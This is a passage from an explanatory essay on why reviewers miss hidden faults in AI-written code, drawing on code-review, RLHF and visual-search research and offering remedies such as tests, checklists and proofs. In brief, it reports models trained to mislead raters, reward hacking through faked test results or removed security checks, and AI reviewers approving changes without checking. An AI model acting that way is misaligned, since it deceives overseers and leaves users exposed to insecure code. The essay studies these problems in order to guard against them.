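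AI reviewers also sometimes approved changes with very little checking. At low effort, Opus 5.5 produced no reasoning before its verdict in 18 of 90 reviews. It accepted all 18 changes, six of which were wrong.

Some of the accepted changes labelled "wrong" may not be wrong. For 32 of the 55, an AI coder judged that the original request didn't call for the behaviour that the failing test checked. With those 32 excluded, the experiment was too small to show that more effort helped. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI system review every change, but the results don't make that product look good.

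The two benchmarks conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Yang and colleagues gave credit if the bug appeared anywhere in the first five comments, while Shen and colleagues required the reviewer to reject the whole change. Shen and colleagues also selected changes that had already passed one set of tests, which removes the easier faults. When a developer's agent has just made all the tests pass, any remaining faults are also of the harder kind.

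The system doing the review also matters. When an AI agent reviewed agent-written code in Zhong and colleagues' data, it was reviewing its own work in 94% of the conversations. A model that left out a permission check when writing a function may also miss the omission when reviewing it. Findings also help only if developers act on them, and in the same projects developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people.

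### Human ratings as a training signal

Reviewers' oversights can also affect the next model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. If raters approve code once its visible faults are gone, training rewards removing visible faults but does little to reduce hidden ones.

Suppose that a rater approves any program in which they notice no fault. Let v be the chance that the program still has a visible fault, which the rater always notices, and l the chance that it has a latent one, which the rater notices with probability d. If the two kinds of fault are unrelated, the chance of approval is

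(1 − v) × (1 − d × l)

The table compares four models, with d set to 3% in one column and 46% in the other. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 3% of reviewers found the logging flaw without being asked to look for security problems, and 46% found it when asked.

| Model | Approval when raters notice 3% of latent faults | Approval when raters notice 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 10% visible faults, 20% latent | 89.5% | 81.7% |
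| Half as many visible faults | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| Half as many latent faults | 89.7% | 85.9% |
| Half as many visible faults, twice as many latent | 93.9% | 77.5% |

With inattentive raters, halving the latent faults barely raises approval. The model in the last row doubles them and still gets far more approval than the starting point. Such raters would reward an agent in the same way for clearing an error by removing a security check. With attentive raters, the same behaviour lowers approval, and removing latent faults raises it nearly as much as removing visible ones.

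This makes the claim about repairs relevant to training. If watching an agent fix a crash makes raters read the remaining code less closely, d will be lowest in sessions where the agent has just made a repair. Training would then favour agents whose first drafts have obvious faults that they can quickly fix. This prediction is speculative because nobody has yet measured the effect it depends on.

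An early experiment showed that training can make wrong code harder for people to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people with programming experience only a few minutes to judge each program a model wrote before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the task, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

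The models in that experiment were much weaker than today's, and a stronger model can earn approval more often by writing correct code. The programming reward also came from a couple of simple tests that approximated a hurried person's checks, not from live ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of training a model against shallow checks than about any particular group of raters.

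Shallow automated checks have caused similar problems since then. Bodkin and colleagues list reports of models that left implementations incomplete or faked the results of failing tests. These are cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The reports don't show how many latent faults in current AI-written code are due to training. Developers can strengthen the training signal by adding security tests or giving raters more time.

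An AI reviewer could also supply the ratings. At high effort, Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of the wrong changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to the attentive raters in the table than to the inattentive ones. But if it regularly overlooks one kind of fault, it will do so in every rating, whereas a group of people might include someone who thinks to check permissions. Resolved comments would be a much worse signal. If changing the commented line is enough to mark a comment as resolved, an agent could earn its reward by reformatting the line without fixing the fault.

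## Review procedures that keep attention on code that already works

Hidden faults do harm whether or not repairs cause developers to overlook them, so a team can reasonably change how it reviews code before anyone has run the three-condition experiment. Researchers have tested a few possible remedies on programmers. The evidence for others comes from studies of people searching X-rays, airport luggage or letters on a screen, and may not carry over to code.

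### Reading before repairing

Developers who read the whole function before repairing anything would see the lines that the repair leaves unchanged before a passing test makes it tempting to stop. In a study by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers found one fault much more often when its file came first. Those reviewers were reviewing a change, so it is an inference that reading order would also help a developer who is repairing a crash.

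Radiologists get similar advice. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, recommend surveying the whole mammogram before concentrating on the obvious finding, then searching the image again. This advice is based on expert opinion, not a trial.

The letter searches in which the first target disappeared suggest instead that a developer who postpones a known repair might read worse. Reading the code before running it for the first time avoids this conflict, because the developer doesn't yet know of any fault. Some of that reading will be wasted if the code turns out to be unusable or the repair rewrites lines the developer has already read. The waste hardly matters for 13 lines, but with several thousand, the developer could limit the early reading to the parts that control who can see or change data.

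An automated review can also narrow attention too early. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's review stayed near the lines it had flagged. Reviewers might avoid this by writing their own comments before reading the AI system's comments, which adds little time because the system can run while they read the code. However, the experiment compared starting from GPT-4's review with having no such review, so it doesn't show how well people review code when they read the AI comments last.

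### A second reader

A second reviewer who didn't make the repair isn't preoccupied with the crash and has no reason to think of the code as their own. How much they add depends on why the first reviewer missed the fault. If their misses are independent and each has a 50% chance of finding a fault, at least one of them will find it 75% of the time. The second reviewer adds nothing if both miss the fault for the same reason, such as not knowing that a certain method of protecting passwords is weak.

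*Errors in visual search* separates these possibilities by showing people each display of letters twice. In the simplest version of the task, misses were almost purely random, so missing a target once barely predicted missing it again. That favours a second look, even by the same person. Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that second opinions on tissue samples and X-rays had variable effects, and that extra independent readings of mammograms modestly raised cancer detection.

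For some faults in code, telling a reviewer what to look for helps more than adding a second reviewer. If misses in Braz and colleagues' experiment were independent, it would take about 20 uninstructed reviewers to have the same chance of finding the password in the error log as one reviewer who was looking for security problems.

A second reader also roughly doubles the reading time, and each reader may leave the hard parts to the other. One uninstructed participant explained a missed flaw by writing, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

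### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues told three of their four groups that they were interested in security and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those groups also got a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a popular security guide, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code under review. Both covered the two planted flaws.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the error log | Found the weak password protection |
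|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but its count of 28 out of 41 gives 68%.)

The instruction made reviewers much more likely to find a flaw, and the checklists had no detectable further effect. Among instructed reviewers, 72% found at least one flaw, three times the rate among uninstructed reviewers (24%). Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

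The remedy helps when reviewers' attention is on the wrong thing. Nine of the uninstructed reviewers said they missed the logging flaw because they were concentrating on something other than security. The remedy helps less when reviewers lack knowledge, which was the main reason instructed reviewers gave for overlooking the weak password protection.

Braz and colleagues also considered whether finding one flaw had stopped uninstructed reviewers from looking for the other. They repeated the analysis as if everyone who found one flaw had found both, and the instruction still had a clear effect. So this can't explain the difference between the groups, though it may still have happened to some reviewers.

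Reviewers seldom mention security unless prompted. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, collected 432,585 review comments from four open-source projects, searched them for security-related words and read the 20,995 matches. Of all the comments collected, 614, or about one in 700, identified a security defect. The search will have missed some such comments, and many of the changes probably had no security defect to find.

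The effect of an instruction seems to depend on what it tells people to look for. In *Great expectations*, a visual search experiment, instructions led one group to expect more targets than the other group did. When a display had two targets, the groups found both about equally often (53% with high expectations, 56% with low). Warning reviewers that the code probably has more faults may therefore do little, but asking them to look for a particular kind may help a lot.

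The instruction is only one sentence long, but it could draw attention away from ordinary bugs. Braz and colleagues couldn't measure this because they had removed other problems from the code. Their reviewers also saw the instruction only once. If it appeared on every pull request, people might stop noticing it, as they might with labels on AI-written code.

### What radiology has tried

Radiologists have had little success in preventing subsequent search misses. One proposal from the 1960s was to have them search each image in a fixed order, and a checklist is one way to make people do that.

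Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, had 20 readers use a checklist on 57 chest X-rays, with and without an added nodule. The nodule didn't make them less accurate at detecting the other abnormalities, but they did worse overall than readers in an earlier experiment who had described their search aloud while examining the same X-rays. The chance of rating a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one was 68% with the checklist and 75% with the spoken description, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers advised against using a checklist for this purpose.

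Readers had to look away from the X-ray to use that checklist, so a later experiment had radiologists go through a checklist aloud. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) found in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* that, even with the spoken checklist, adding a nodule to the X-ray made 20 radiologists much more reluctant to report anything else.

Tools that point to suspicious areas did no better. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which dyes that make abnormalities stand out led people to miss more second targets, perhaps because the dyes drew attention away from the rest of the image. In another experiment, computer-generated marks on suspicious areas made no difference. These results are a reason to be cautious about review tools that highlight risky lines of code, since a missing check has no line to highlight.

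Of the remedies listed here, only describing the search aloud helped, and researchers had introduced it to classify errors, not prevent them. A developer could do the same by explaining each line of the invoice function to a colleague. Saying "This fetches the invoice with the number in the address" could prompt one of them to ask who typed the number. This is easy to try, but it isn't an established remedy for code review, because nobody in the X-ray experiments was reading code.

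Making people look for longer may not help if they are reluctant to report problems. Berbaum and Krupinski, in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, found the same reluctance even though the added nodule didn't affect readers' accuracy or the time they spent. If repairs affect developers this way, reviews should make it easy to raise a doubt. For example, it is easier to ask "Should every customer be able to open every invoice?" than to claim that the function is insecure.

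Checklists have worked better in other settings, including reviews of computer-generated work. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested one for automatically generated radiotherapy plans. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors without it and then 35 of 40 with it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone used the checklist second. In a separate test, trainees with the checklist found 70% of errors and those without it found 53%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

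The radiotherapy and code results are compatible, because the physicists' checklist was compared with no checklist, whereas everyone with a checklist in Braz and colleagues' experiment also had the security instruction. A checklist alone might have helped there too, by reminding people that security mattered. But more than half of the reviewers whose checklist covered the logging flaw still missed it. They could answer each question with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". A question such as "Which line stops one customer from opening another's invoice?" would be harder to answer without reading the code, though the experiment didn't include one like it.

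### Planted faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have found nothing else. Airports have this problem because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many therefore use software that inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was false. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who find too few false threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners at the airport in that study found 88% of the false threats.

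In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among other letters, and each was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed 50 extra displays into 150 ordinary ones. Every extra display had a target, and it was the same letter 80% of the time. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another experiment, the extra displays did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared in them.

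Planting crashes or wrong dates in code would therefore probably not help developers notice missing permission checks. A company would have to plant missing permission checks, for instance by deleting a real one from a copy of a change before review, and make sure the deletion never reached the live website. Reviewing planted errors would also take time, since one in four displays in the students' experiment was extra.

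The planted faults must also look natural. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with false threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visual flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon lying where no attacker would hide it. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Developers could similarly learn to recognise a planted deletion by the odd gap it leaves in otherwise tidy code.

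Researchers often plant faults to study code review, as in the classroom experiment with C programs. Planted faults can also be used to check reviewers routinely. For example, *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes 65 defects planted in copies of AI-written scientific software. Automated checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of them.

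The researchers also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that got past the automated checks, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. A test of human reviewers would also need sound changes as controls, because otherwise someone who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

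Planted faults are more useful for judging a review procedure than for judging an individual reviewer. If a developer finds 10 out of 20, their true rate could be from about 30% to 70%. But a company could combine the results from all its reviewers, and compare how often they find faults planted in code that a repair left unchanged with how often they find faults planted in code that worked from the start. That would be a rough version of the first comparison in the three-condition experiment. The code that needed repairs might be harder to read, so the company would have to compare similar changes.

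### Displays, tests and proofs

Another approach is to make checking easier, so that less depends on how carefully people read. Some programming tools show the value of each variable beside the code as it runs. Suppose Bob opens invoice 1041, which belongs to Alice:

```python
row = db.find_one("invoices", number=number)  # number = 1041

# row["owner_id"] = 7
...
"customer": row["customer_name"],             # "Alice Chen"
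```

With the values displayed, developers no longer have to work them out in their heads, and they could see at once that the repaired date line turns an American 01/02/2026 into 1 February. But they could notice the missing ownership check only if they logged in as Bob, because every value looks right when they log in as Alice. The function also never refers to the current user, so a display limited to the function's variables wouldn't show who had made the request.

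Tests derived from requirements force the developer to consider Bob, provided that the requirements include him. The developer asked the AI system for a function that returns an invoice by its number, and a test based on that request passes. But the company wanted customers to view *their* invoices, and the request left out the rule contained in that word. One way to recover such rules is to list everyone who might use the function before looking at the code:

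| Who requests invoice 1041 | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Someone who isn't logged in | The website refuses |
| Alice, who owns it | The invoice appears |
| Bob, another customer | "Not found" |
| An accountant at the company | Nobody has decided |

A test for the third row fails until someone adds the ownership check, even if the developer reads the code carelessly after fixing the date. The list takes a few minutes to write, and the tests need updating whenever the rules change. The list will still miss any kind of user or misuse that its author doesn't think of.

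Unlike a test, a machine-checked proof shows that code has a property for every input the property covers. The programmer states the property in a formal language, and a program checks each step of the proof. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take a huge amount of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

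A proof can replace reading only for the property it covers. One of the new proofs rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs, for inputs up to a set size. It wouldn't rule out a program that gives the right data to the wrong person. For the invoice function, someone might choose to prove that:

for every logged-in user u and every existing invoice n, the function returns n to u

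Apart from the date crash, the faulty function has this property, and adding the ownership check would make the proof fail. The property the company needs is:

for every user u and invoice n, if the function returns n to u, then u owns n

An attempt to prove this property for the faulty function would fail, with Bob and invoice 1041 as a counterexample. But a function that returned nothing to anybody would satisfy it, so the company would also have to prove that owners can see their own invoices.

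*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) shows that a proof can succeed for the wrong reason. The researchers prepared 12 deliberately flawed combinations of code, stated properties and proofs. In some, the property specified too little about the result. The proof checker accepted all 12. An AI audit identified 10 of the flaws and accepted all 12 sound versions. An expert who already knew the proposed flaws needed about five minutes to check each pair. Reviewers therefore still need to read carefully when code comes with a proof, but they can read a much shorter statement of what the code should do instead of the code itself.

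### Where the missing ownership check would surface

The steps below apply the most promising of these remedies to the invoice function. They leave out planted faults because those train a team over many reviews and can't check a particular function.

| Step | What happens to the missing check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List who might request an invoice, and write a test for each | It surfaces when the test for Bob fails | Reasoning from the example |
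| 2. Read the whole function before running it, looking for security problems | The developer may notice it | Experiments on code support the instruction; reading before a repair is an inference from file order and radiology |
| 3. Repair the date line and rerun every test | The date tests pass, but the test for Bob still fails | Reasoning from the example |
| 4. Read an AI reviewer's comments | The reviewer may ask who should have access | Benchmarks on code support using AI reviewers, but not this order |
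| 5. Ask a second person to look for security problems | They may notice it if the developer didn't | Experiments on code support the instruction; the benefit of a second reader is an inference from medicine and visual search |

The team could discover the missing check as early as the first step, before the developer knows about the crash. If nobody thinks of Bob, a person looking for security problems has the best remaining chance of finding it. If the developer and the second reader each had a 46% chance of noticing it, as instructed reviewers had with the logging flaw, and their misses were independent, at least one of them would notice it 71% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a team that forgot about Bob when writing the list may forget about him when reading the code.

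A small team could skip the second reader for code that only arranges buttons, but not for the invoice function, which controls access to private records. The five steps can't settle what should happen when an accountant opens Alice's invoice. Someone at the company has to decide that before a reviewer, a test or a proof can check whether the code does it.
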